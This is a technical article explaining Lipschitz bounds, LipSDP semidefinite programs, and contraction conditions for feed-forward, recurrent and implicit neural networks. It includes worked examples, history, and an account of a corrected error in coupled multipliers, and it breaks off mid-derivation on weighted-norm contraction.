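# Semidefinite constraints for contracting and Lipschitz-bounded neural networks, and what they guarantee about convergence and robustness

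## Layers, Lipschitz bounds, contractions and matrix inequalities

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function gives useful outputs on a set of examples. Ordinary training doesn't limit how sharply the output can change when the input changes slightly. A semidefinite constraint is a matrix inequality on the adjustable numbers, and any network that satisfies it has a known upper bound on this sensitivity. Engineers want such a bound mainly for robustness and convergence. An image classifier with a low bound and a clear lead for one class keeps its answer when someone alters the pixels slightly. A network that repeatedly takes its own output as its next input converges if the bound is below 1. A low bound doesn't make the answers correct, since a network that outputs zero for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity.

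### Layers, lengths and stretching

The simplest kind of network is feed-forward, passing data through a fixed sequence of layers without loops. Each layer takes a vector x of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix W of weights, adds a vector b of biases, and applies a fixed one-variable function σ, the activation function, to every entry of the result. The layer computes σ(Wx + b), and each entry of its output is one neuron. The most common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With W = 2 and b = −1, a single ReLU neuron turns the input 3 into 5 and the input 0 into 0. Another common choice is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The convolutional layers of image networks have the same form, because a convolution is multiplication by a large, highly structured matrix.

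Defining sensitivity requires a measure of distance. The Euclidean length ‖x‖ of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5, and the distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. It equals the largest singular value of W, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W'W, where W' is W with rows and columns swapped. A matrix with 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has spectral norm 3. The eigenvalues of W itself can all be smaller than its spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) has 0 as its only eigenvalue, but it sends (0, 1) to (2, 0), so its spectral norm is 2.

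A function f has the Lipschitz bound L if ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v. The function 3x + 1 has the bound 3. For example, the inputs 0 and 2 are 2 apart, and their outputs 1 and 7 are 6 apart. 5 is also a valid bound, but a less informative one. The smallest valid bound is called the Lipschitz constant. It is usually hard to compute for a network, so people look for an upper estimate that they can prove. The condition is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a professor at Bonn. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), he first wrote down an inequality of this kind while studying Fourier series, and later used the condition to determine when a differential equation has only one solution.

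A map with a Lipschitz bound L of at most 1 is non-expansive. ReLU is an example. It sends the inputs 2 and −1, which are 3 apart, to the outputs 2 and 0, which are 2 apart. A contraction is a map from a space to itself with a bound below 1, called its contraction factor, ρ. The map 0.5x + 1 halves every distance, so its factor is 0.5. Applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and these values approach 2. Repeating a contraction always converges to one point, which is the same from every start, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. A bound of exactly 1 does not guarantee convergence. For example, the map x + 1 is non-expansive, but repeating it never converges.

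Whether a map is a contraction can also depend on how length is measured. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral norm of about 2.1, so applying it once can more than double a vector's length. If length is instead measured as √(x₁² + 100x₂²), which counts the second coordinate ten times as heavily, the same matrix shrinks every vector to at most 0.61 of its former length, so applying it repeatedly drives every vector to zero. This second measure of length is a weighted norm, √(x'Px), where P is positive definite, meaning that it is symmetric and x'Px is positive for every nonzero x. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses norms of this sort to state its conditions for recurrent networks, which feed their state back into themselves.

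### The product bound

Lipschitz bounds multiply when functions follow one another. If f has the bound L₁ and g has the bound L₂, then

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L₂‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖u − v‖.

The same argument works inside a layer. Feed it two inputs u and v. After the weights and biases, the two results differ by W(u − v), because the biases cancel, and this difference has length at most ‖W‖ times ‖u − v‖. Then comes the activation function. If its slope between any two points is never steeper than 1, up or down, no entry of the difference grows, and neither does the length. So the layer has the Lipschitz bound ‖W‖, and a network with K layers has the bound

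L = ‖W_K‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖.

This is the product bound. It is cheap, since standard routines find the largest singular value of each matrix separately.

Not every popular activation function meets the condition. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list the Lipschitz constants. ReLU and tanh have a constant of 1. The sigmoid, another S-shaped curve, has a constant of 1/4, though some earlier work gave it as 1. GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13, so each GELU layer multiplies the network's bound by that factor. A layer with a skip connection adds its input to its output, computing x + φ(x). Its bound is 1 plus the bound of φ, so this bound can never prove that the layer is a contraction. Self-attention, the characteristic layer of transformer language models, has no finite bound over unrestricted inputs, because its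 sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Transformers therefore fall outside the theory unless the designer changes that layer or limits its inputs.

The product bound can grow or shrink exponentially with depth. It is 1,024 for ten layers with spectral norm 2 and about 0.35 for ten layers with spectral norm 0.9. *Parseval Networks* (2017), an early proposal for training robust networks, describes the network's Lipschitz constant itself as growing exponentially with depth. But the product can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, with a ReLU in between and no biases. Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. Together, the two layers compute the ReLU of the input, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is loose because it assumes that the direction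 one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which need not be true. Brau and colleagues therefore consider the product a typically over-pessimistic estimate for a network trained without constraints.

How small a Lipschitz bound has to be depends on how the network is used. Consider a classifier that runs once per image, gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Its scores move at most L times as far as the input does, though no Lipschitz bound applies to the picked class, which changes abruptly. If the top score leads by enough, the same class therefore stays on top throughout some neighbourhood of the input, and the provable size of that neighbourhood is the certified radius. This radius depends on the lead relative to L, so L = 1 has no special significance here. Dividing all the scores by a thousand divides both the lead and L by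 a thousand and leaves the radius unchanged.

When a network runs repeatedly on its own output, a Lipschitz constant L below 1 guarantees that any two runs converge. After k rounds, the distance between them is at most Lᵏ times the starting distance. With L = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce it to at most about half a percent of its starting value. With L = 1.1, the bound grows to 117 times the starting distance, so it can't establish convergence, although the network may still converge for reasons the bound doesn't capture. In *Accelerating Dynamical System Simulations with Contracting and Physics-Projected Neural-Newton Solvers*, Chevalier, Stiasny and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) trained a network to imitate the steps of Newton's method, which solves equations by successive correction, and wanted to guarantee that feeding the network its own output would lead to a single answer. The same concern arises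 with implicit networks, which define their output as the solution of an equation and often find it by iteration.

### Writing a spectral norm as a matrix inequality

The task is to limit the layers' spectral norms, or a tighter Lipschitz bound than their product, as the weights change. Matrix inequalities are a convenient way to express this constraint.

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if x'Mx ≥ 0 for every vector x. Equivalently, M has no negative eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is positive semidefinite because its eigenvalues are 1 and 3. Positive entries are not enough to make a matrix positive semidefinite. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues −1 and 3, and the vector x = (1, −1) gives x'Mx = −2. The notation A ⪯ B means that B − A is positive semidefinite.

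A linear matrix inequality is a requirement of this kind in which the unknowns enter linearly. Its general form, as Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, define it, is

F₀ + x₁F₁ + … + xₘFₘ > 0,

where the F's are given symmetric matrices, the numbers x₁ to xₘ are unknown, and "> 0" means positive definite; the version with ⪰ is the non-strict one. If all the F's are diagonal, this is nothing more than a list of ordinary linear inequalities. The set of solutions is always convex: if two choices of the unknowns satisfy the inequality, so does every point on the straight line between them. That property is what makes the problem tractable for a computer, since a search over a convex set for the minimum of a linear function cannot get stuck at a false one.

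The trouble is that a limit on a spectral norm does not look linear. The condition ‖W‖ ≤ c says that WW' ⪯ c²I, where I is the identity matrix, and WW' contains products of weights. The Schur complement gets rid of the products at the price of a bigger matrix. Take a symmetric matrix made of four blocks, with rows (Q, S) and (S', R), and let R be positive definite. Split a test vector into two parts p and q to match. The quantity that must never be negative is then

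p'Qp + 2p'Sq + q'Rq.

For a given p, completing the square shows that the quadratic form is smallest at q = −R⁻¹S'p, where it equals p'(Q − SR⁻¹S')p. So the big matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when the smaller matrix Q − SR⁻¹S', its Schur complement, is.

Now put cI in both diagonal blocks, for a positive number c, and W in the corner:

```
M  =  | cI   W  |
      | W'   cI |
```

The Schur complement is cI − WW'/c. It is positive semidefinite exactly when WW' ⪯ c²I, or equivalently when the spectral norm of W is at most c. M is linear in both W and c. W need not be square, as long as the two identity blocks have matching sizes.

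For example, suppose W is a scalar and c = 1. If W = 0.8, M has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and its eigenvalues are 0.2 and 1.8, so M is positive semidefinite. If W = 1.2, the eigenvalues are −0.2 and 2.2, so the test fails. In general, each singular value s of W gives M the two eigenvalues c − s and c + s, so the smallest eigenvalue of M is c minus the spectral norm of W. Chevalier and colleagues used this block matrix as a training constraint with c = 1 − ε for a small positive ε, because a contraction needs a bound strictly below 1.

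Bounds in weighted norms can also be written as matrix inequalities. A matrix W multiplies lengths in the norm given by P by at most ρ when W'PW ⪯ ρ²P. With W and ρ fixed, this is a linear matrix inequality in P, so a computer can search for a suitable P. In the earlier example with spectral norm 2.1, P = diag(1, 100) satisfies the inequality for ρ = 0.7. If W is also unknown, the inequality again contains products of unknowns and is no longer linear, which is an obstacle in training.

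A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to a linear matrix inequality. For example, minimising c subject to M ⪰ 0 gives the spectral norm of W. Singular value routines compute this norm much faster, but a semidefinite program is useful when there are further unknowns, such as P. According to Boyd and colleagues, solving a semidefinite program means either establishing that no values satisfy the inequality or finding values that do, with an objective within a chosen accuracy of the true minimum. For W = 0.8, the solver should therefore return something like 0.8000001. Stopping slightly early does not invalidate the guarantee, because any c that satisfies the inequality is a valid bound, even if it is not the smallest.

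### Two histories

Boyd and colleagues trace the use of linear matrix inequalities in stability analysis to about 1890, when Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that the linear system dx/dt = Ax converges to zero from every starting point if and only if some positive definite matrix P makes A'P + PA negative definite. Lyapunov could solve this inequality by hand, as a set of linear equations.

The step that matters for neural networks came in the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when A. I. Lur'e, V. N. Postnikov and others studied control systems in which every component was linear except one, such as an actuator that responds disproportionately to large commands. They assumed only that this component's graph lay between two straight lines through the origin, which bounds the slope from the origin to any point on the curve, and asked whether the feedback loop was stable for every such curve. Replacing the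 curve with each straight line in the permitted range and checking the resulting linear systems is not enough to prove this, although Mark Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that it was. Some loops are stable with every such line but oscillate for ever with a suitable curve.

Lur'e's group worked out its conditions by hand, which limited them to systems with two or three state variables. In the early 1960s, Vladimir Yakubovich, Vasile Popov, Rudolf Kalman and others found graphical tests that handled larger systems, but these did not extend usefully to more than one nonlinear component. That would have ruled out neural networks, where every neuron adds a nonlinearity. E. S. Pyatnitskii and V. I. Skorodinskii removed the restriction in 1982 by formulating the version with several nonlinearities as a convex problem and solving it by computer. Fast solvers followed after Yurii Nesterov and Arkadii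 Nemirovskii extended interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the permitted set, to matrix inequalities in 1988. By 1994, Boyd and colleagues considered a control problem solved once it had been reduced to matrix inequalities.

In modern notation a Lur'e system in discrete time has the update

x⁺ = Ax + BΨ(Cx),

where x is the state, x⁺ the next state, and Ψ the nonlinear part. Set A to zero, B to the identity and C to a weight matrix W, and the update becomes Ψ(Wx), a neural network layer applied to its own output. Gokhale and colleagues treat recurrent networks as a subclass of Lur'e-type systems for this reason, with the difference that a network's external input usually sits inside the nonlinearity. They also ask for a little more than Lur'e did. The slope between any two points of the activation function must lie in a fixed interval, not only the slope measured from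 the origin, since the aim is to compare two arbitrary runs of the network. For ReLU and tanh the interval runs from 0 to 1. The old habit of covering a whole class of curves at once survives in the word "absolute": *absolute contractivity*, as *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) uses the term, holds uniformly over all nonlinearities in a class. An engineer can then swap tanh for ReLU without redoing the proof. The cost is that the weights must satisfy a condition strict enough for the worst function in the class, including functions that no one would ever use.

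The other history begins with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a well-trained network misclassify it. They called such inputs adversarial examples. To understand how such small changes could have such a large effect, they bounded the network's Lipschitz constant layer by layer, as described above. (They call a ReLU "contractive" where the usage here is non-expansive.) For AlexNet, the bounds for the eight layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, and their product is about 793,000.

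That number allows for adversarial examples but doesn't prove that any exist, since the true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller. A small bound, however, does rule them out, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out. Much of the later work has tried to get bounds that are small but still valid, either by training networks whose layers stretch less or by finding a tighter estimate than the product. Work on Lur'e systems had already produced a method for finding tighter estimates, which combines the slope limits of many nonlinear components in one matrix inequality. In 2019 Fazlyab and colleagues applied it to whole feed-forward networks in a semidefinite program called LipSDP.

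## Certifying a Lipschitz bound with one matrix inequality

LipSDP computes an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant because the exact constant is impractical to compute for all but small networks. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Each hidden neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. As long as the same neurons stay on, the output changes linearly with the input, through the matrix W₂SW₁, where S is diagonal with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of W₂SW₁ over all the patterns S that occur in some region of the input space. This maximum is hard to compute because n hidden neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about a million for n = 20 and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300.

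Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with a single hidden ReLU layer, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of maximising s'Hs, for a positive definite matrix H, over all vectors s with entries between 0 and 1. The maximum always lies at a corner, where every entry is 0 or 1. They factor H as W₁W₁', use W₁ as the first layer of a network, and let the output layer add up the hidden neurons. If s marks active neurons with 1 and inactive ones with 0, the network's matrix for that pattern is s'W₁, and its squared norm is s'Hs. Since W₁ is invertible, every pattern occurs for some input. The squared Lipschitz constant therefore equals the maximum of s'Hs, so an algorithm that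 computed the constant quickly would also solve the quadratic problem quickly.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved this when length is measured by the sum of the absolute entries or by the largest absolute entry. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a stronger result for networks with two hidden layers, which also covers Euclidean length. The proof relies on the fact that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. It passes that output through one more ReLU neuron. If the output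 is never positive, the enlarged network is zero everywhere and has Lipschitz constant 0. Otherwise, for the networks in the proof, the constant is positive. An algorithm that approximated the constant to within any finite factor would distinguish these two cases and so solve the NP-hard problem. LipSDP runs in polynomial time, so unless P = NP, for any given factor there are networks on which it overestimates the constant by more than that factor.

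Exact methods exist for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP passes the on-off patterns to an integer-programming solver. It takes exponential time in the worst case, and they thought it unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers. Testing many pairs of inputs takes less computation but gives only a lower bound, since the steepest place may lie between the samples. A guarantee needs an upper bound, which the product bound provides. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough for a fine grid search to come close to the true constant. For a ten-layer network, the grid search found 17.1, while the product bound was 19,248.

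All of these numbers can be global or local. A global bound holds for every pair of inputs, while a local bound holds only for pairs within a chosen set. The ReLU network σ(2x) − σ(x − 10) has slope 0 for negative x, slope 2 between 0 and 10, and slope 1 beyond 10. Its global Lipschitz constant is 2, but its local constant on the inputs above 10 is 1. A local bound is enough to certify one image against small changes and can be much smaller than the global bound. However, each new image needs a new computation. LipSDP gives a global bound, so one computation covers every input.

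### One quadratic inequality for each neuron

The derivation compares the network's outputs on two inputs, u and v. Let d = u − v. The inputs to the hidden neurons differ by z = W₁d, because the biases cancel. Let h be the difference between the hidden neurons' outputs. The network's outputs then differ by W₂h, and the aim is to prove that ‖W₂h‖ ≤ L‖d‖ with L as small as possible.

What connects h to z is the activation function, and LipSDP uses only one fact about it, the slope restriction. With slopes between 0 and 1, as for ReLU and tanh, each hᵢ lies somewhere between 0 and zᵢ. The two numbers hᵢ and zᵢ − hᵢ therefore never have opposite signs, and

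hᵢ(zᵢ − hᵢ) ≥ 0.

When the input of a ReLU neuron moves from −1 to 2, the input changes by z = 3 and the output by h = 2, so the product h(z − h) is 2 × 1 = 2. If the output had overshot to h = 4 or moved the wrong way to h = −1, the product would have been −4. For slopes between α and β instead of 0 and 1, the inequality is (hᵢ − αzᵢ)(βzᵢ − hᵢ) ≥ 0. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues chose this quadratic form in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) because squared lengths are also quadratic, so both fit into one symmetric matrix.

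The inequality omits the biases, the shape of the activation curve, and where on the curve the neuron operates, so the bound holds for every choice of biases and every activation function with slopes in the interval. It still uses more information than the product bound, which uses only |hᵢ| ≤ |zᵢ| and so also allows slopes down to −1, which ReLU and tanh never have. An interval wider than necessary can loosen the bound. Fazlyab and colleagues used 0 to 1 for the sigmoid, whose slopes never exceed 1/4. Their bound is valid for sigmoid networks, but with one hidden layer it is four times what the narrower interval would give.

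### Adding the inequalities

Each neuron now gets a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, which sets how heavily the proof relies on that neuron's slope restriction. Multiplying an inequality by a non-negative number preserves it, and so does adding several together, so

Σ 2λᵢhᵢ(zᵢ − hᵢ) ≥ 0

whenever h comes from a real pair of inputs. (The factor 2 only avoids fractions later.) Suppose someone finds multipliers and a number L for which

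L²‖d‖² − ‖W₂h‖² ≥ Σ 2λᵢhᵢ(zᵢ − hᵢ), with z = W₁d,

holds for all vectors d and h whatsoever, including values of h that no activation function could produce. For the values that do occur, the right side is at least zero. So the left side is too, which means ‖W₂h‖ ≤ L‖d‖, and L is a Lipschitz bound. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure.

Demanding the inequality for all d and h sounds wasteful, but it is what makes the problem solvable. With everything moved to the left side, the requirement is that a quadratic form in d and h is never negative, and that is a matrix inequality. Writing T for the diagonal matrix of multipliers, it is

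```
|  L²I     −W₁'T        |
| −TW₁     2T − W₂'W₂   |   ⪰ 0
```

The weights are known, and the inequality is linear in the unknowns, which are L² and one multiplier per hidden neuron. Minimising L² is therefore a semidefinite program, and LipSDP's bound is the square root of the minimum. For given multipliers that make the lower right block positive definite, the Schur complement gives the smallest L² directly, as the largest eigenvalue of W₁'T(2T − W₂'W₂)⁻¹TW₁.

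This step can also loosen the bound. Once the activation function is replaced by an interval of slopes, the exact worst case is the largest norm of W₂SW₁ over diagonal matrices S with entries between 0 and 1. Scaman and Virmaux showed that this maximisation is NP-hard. Adding the inequalities with fixed multipliers gives an upper bound on the maximum, which may or may not equal it.

### An example with two neurons

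Consider f(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x), which has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. W₁ is the column (2, 1), with spectral norm √5, and W₂ is the row (1, −1), with spectral norm √2. The product bound is √10, about 3.16.

Rescaling the hidden neurons improves the bound slightly. Multiplying the weights into each neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves W₂SW₁ unchanged, because diagonal matrices commute, so the product of the two rescaled norms is still a valid bound. Leaving the first neuron alone and using √2 for the second gives norms of √6 and √1.5, whose product is 3. The output changes by (2s₁ − s₂)d, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two neurons between the two inputs. Any method that uses only the fact that slopes lie between −1 and 1 has to allow for s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, which gives a change of 3d, so no other rescaling does better.

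With slopes between 0 and 1, the factor 2s₁ − s₂ lies between −1 and 2, so the best bound one could hope for is 2. LipSDP finds it, with the multipliers 1 and 2. For L² = 4 the matrix is

```
|  4   −2   −2 |
| −2    1    1 |
| −2    1    3 |
```

and its quadratic form is (2d − h₁ − h₂)² + 2h₂², which is clearly never negative. Written out in full, the certificate is an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out the brackets:

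4d² − (h₁ − h₂)² = 2h₁(2d − h₁) + 4h₂(d − h₂) + (2d − h₁ − h₂)² + 2h₂².

The first two terms on the right are the slope restrictions of the two neurons, each scaled by its multiplier, and the last two are squares. So the left side is never negative, and the output h₁ − h₂ never changes by more than 2|d|. Requiring both neurons to share one multiplier loosens the bound from 2 to about 2.08, even with the best shared value of about 1.32.

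The true Lipschitz constant of this network with ReLU is 1, since the function is 2x − x = x for positive x and 0 for negative x. LipSDP misses this because its matrix inequality does not encode that, without biases, both neurons switch on at the same input and so always have the same activation slope. If the second neuron has a bias of −10, the network becomes σ(2x) − σ(x − 10), the function from the discussion of local bounds. Between 0 and 10, only the first neuron is on, so the Lipschitz constant is 2. The weights are the same in both cases, so a method that ignores the biases has to return at least 2 for both.

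### More than one hidden layer

With more layers the proof has the same structure and more terms. Let h₁ now stand for the vector of output differences in the first hidden layer and h₂ for the same in the second. The inputs to the second layer differ by W₂h₁, so its slope restrictions link h₂ to W₂h₁ in the same way that those of the first layer link h₁ to W₁d. Give each layer its own diagonal matrix of multipliers, T₁ and T₂, and let W₃ produce the output. Adding everything up gives

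```
|  L²I     −W₁'T₁     0             |
| −T₁W₁    2T₁       −W₂'T₂         |
|  0       −T₂W₂      2T₂ − W₃'W₃   |   ⪰ 0
```

Each further layer adds a row and column of blocks. Because each layer acts directly only on the next one, all blocks are zero except those on the diagonal and right beside it. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states the inequality in an equivalent form, with the output weights in a separate block. The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, which makes the program slow to solve for large networks. Later methods split up the program. One of them, ECLipsE, works through the network layer by layer instead of finding all the multipliers at once, according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026).

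The inequality always has a solution, as *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out for one hidden layer. At any depth, one solution reproduces the product bound by giving every neuron in a layer the same multiplier, the squared product of the spectral norms of all later layers. LipSDP searches over these multipliers and many others, so its minimum is never larger than the product bound and can be much smaller. For the earlier pair of layers that undo each other's stretching, the product bound is 4, but LipSDP gives the true constant, 1, with the multipliers 1/4 and 4.

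### The experiments of 2019

Fazlyab and colleagues tested two versions that remain in use. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per hidden neuron, as in the derivation above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but less accurate. On a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory, LipSDP-Neuron took about 5 seconds and LipSDP-Layer about 3 for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. With 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 735 seconds, about 140 times as long, and LipSDP-Layer took 473.

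For deep networks, LipSDP can bound pieces of the network separately and multiply the results. This is valid for the same reason as the product bound, but it gives a tighter bound because each piece contains several layers. The largest network tested had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, or 50,000 neurons in all. With the network split into five-layer pieces, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 4.

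Fazlyab and colleagues also published their code, with a small random network as an example. The network has two inputs, hidden layers of 10, 30 and 20 neurons, and two outputs. LipSDP-Layer gives a bound of 39.839 and LipSDP-Neuron gives 36.482. Cutting the network into two-layer pieces raises the LipSDP-Neuron bound by about 3%, to 37.668. This is an easy case, though, because the code draws all the weights between 0 and 1/2, so one neuron's output is never subtracted from another's the way it is in σ(2x) − σ(x).

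The comparison on trained networks used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The networks had five hidden layers and classified more than 97% of the test images correctly. LipSDP-Neuron gave lower bounds than both CPLip and SeqLip. CPLip, by Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet, has a running time that grows exponentially with the number of layers. SeqLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, also lets the slopes range between 0 and 1 but looks for the worst combination by greedy search. That search can stop before it finds the maximum, so SeqLip's result may be below the true constant, as Fazlyab and colleagues noted.

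They also concluded that their bounds on MNIST were almost equal to the true Lipschitz constants, but their evidence doesn't establish this for ReLU networks. They compared the bounds with the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they took to be a lower bound on the true constant. It is a lower bound if all the neurons can have slope 1 at the same time, as in a tanh network without biases at the input zero. With ReLU it may not be. The network σ(x) − σ(−x) returns x and has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2, and LipSDP also returns 2. The norm is still a lower bound on LipSDP's result, because LipSDP assumes only that each neuron's slopes lie between 0 and 1, which is also true of a neuron that passes its input through unchanged. The close agreement therefore shows that LipSDP came close to the smallest bound that any method using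 only these slope limits could prove.

Fazlyab and colleagues also tested classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, using two training methods. One, by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, minimises a provable bound on the worst loss near each training image. The other, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, trains on the worst perturbations that a gradient search can find. On MNIST networks with one hidden layer and at least 95% accuracy, both methods led to lower Lipschitz bounds than ordinary training. In networks with 50 hidden neurons, training against larger perturbations eventually reduced accuracy, and the drops in accuracy coincided with drops in the Lipschitz bound. Because a certified radius depends on the top score's lead over the others as well as on the bound, they also computed the radius for each correctly classified test image, using networks with hidden layers of 100, 50 and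 20 neurons.

### The multipliers that coupled neurons

The 2019 paper presented a third version, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate, but this version is wrong. It had a multiplier for each pair of neurons as well as for each neuron, so T was no longer diagonal. The reasoning was that all the neurons use the same activation function. If two neurons receive the inputs p and q, then (p, σ(p)) and (q, σ(q)) are two points on the same curve, so the slope between them must also lie between 0 and 1.

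That is true within a single run of the network, but a Lipschitz bound compares two runs, and the matrix inequality contains only differences between them. For these differences, the coupled multipliers assumed that h₁ − h₂ always lies between 0 and z₁ − z₂, for any two neurons. This need not hold, because one neuron may be on the flat part of the curve while the other is on the steep part.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the error and gave a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0, and its output stays at 0. The second neuron's input rises from 0 to 1, and its output rises by 1. The difference between the input changes, z₁ − z₂, is therefore 0.5, while the difference between the output changes, h₁ − h₂, is −1, which gives a slope of −2. The quadratic expression that should never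 be negative is −3 (the paper has −2, which doesn't affect the argument).

The original proof failed because it shifted each neuron's activation curve so that the neuron's current position became the origin. The shifted curves still have slopes between 0 and 1, but two neurons at different positions now have different curves, and the argument about pairs needs them to have the same one.

As a result, the matrix inequality can certify false bounds, as the two-neuron example shows. With a single coupled multiplier of 1 and no others, the inequality for σ(2x) − σ(x) holds with L = 1, which is correct for ReLU without biases. But the inequality doesn't contain the biases, so it also certifies L = 1 for σ(2x) − σ(x − 10), even though that function's output goes from 0 to 20 when the input goes from 0 to 10.

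Pauli and colleagues give a more extreme example, a network with two tanh neurons that approximates cosine between −π/2 and π/2 and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. Both hidden neurons have the same input weight, so z₁ − z₂ is always zero. The coupled term then doesn't depend on the input, and the inequality holds for every positive L, however small.

They corrected the error by allowing only diagonal T. A diagonal multiplier relies only on the restriction on each neuron's slope between its own two inputs, which holds for every pair of runs. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer always used diagonal T, so the error doesn't affect the timings or the MNIST comparison. It does affect the test of LipSDP-Network on a random network with 100 hidden neurons, and the remark that its bounds were nearly exact. On the small random network in the published code, LipSDP-Network and LipSDP-Neuron both returned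 36.482 to three decimals, so the extra multipliers made no visible difference there.

Fazlyab and colleagues have since revised their paper to use diagonal multipliers throughout and removed the third version. An appendix keeps the coupling for a different problem, in which one of the two inputs is fixed and the other varies. The constraints then involve the neurons' actual inputs within one run, where the argument about pairs is sound, and the biases enter the matrix. This bounds how far the output can move from its value at the fixed input. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) compares the coupled multipliers with other families for this kind of local bound.

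The correction took a while to spread. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which speeds up the program by exploiting the zeros in the matrix, still allowed T to have nonzero entries off the diagonal. The instructions for the published code describe LipSDP-Network as the most accurate version, so anyone who follows them may get a number that isn't a valid Lipschitz bound.

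Non-diagonal multipliers are valid when the inequality behind them is true. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses full matrices for average pooling, a linear operation that replaces groups of neighbouring values with their mean, but requires diagonal ones for maximum pooling. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, derived non-diagonal multipliers for activation functions that sort their inputs in small groups. Sorting preserves each group's sum, so the output differences between any two runs add up to the same total as the input differences. This equation links the neurons of a group without assuming where on a curve they are.

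## When a network fed its own output is a contraction

LipSDP's bound applies to a single pass through a network. If the network receives its own output as its next input, the question becomes whether repeating it brings any two starting points together. The simplest such network has a single layer and repeats the update

x ← σ(Wx + Bu + b),

where x is the state, u an outside input that stays fixed during the iteration, B the matrix of input weights and b the biases. For two runs with the same u, Bu and b cancel, so only W and the slopes of σ matter.

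Implicit networks use the same formula as an equation, x = σ(Wx + Bu + b), and take its solution x as their hidden state. A final linear layer turns x into the output Cx. Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced a version of this in 2019 as deep equilibrium models, which behave like one layer repeated infinitely often. An ordinary feed-forward network is the special case where x stacks all the hidden layers into one vector and W connects each layer only to the next. Training an implicit network takes little memory because the gradient depends only on the solution, not on the steps used to find it. But for arbitrary weights the equation may have no solution or several, and repeating the update may not find one.

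### Choosing a norm that fits the weights

If the spectral norm of W is below 1 and the activation function is non-expansive, the update is a contraction. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Take

```
W  =  | 0     2 |
      | 0.1   0 |
```

W sends (1, 0) to (0, 0.1) and (0, 1) to (2, 0), so its spectral norm is 2. Applying W twice multiplies every vector by 0.2. The weighted norm √(0.05x₁² + x₂²) corresponds to Q = diag(0.05, 1). Since W'QW = diag(0.01, 0.2) = 0.2Q, each application of W multiplies a vector's weighted norm by √0.2, or about 0.447.

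The activation function doesn't spoil this. It never enlarges the difference in any entry, so it can't enlarge a weighted sum of squared differences either. The whole update contracts by the factor ρ whenever

W'QW ⪯ ρ²Q

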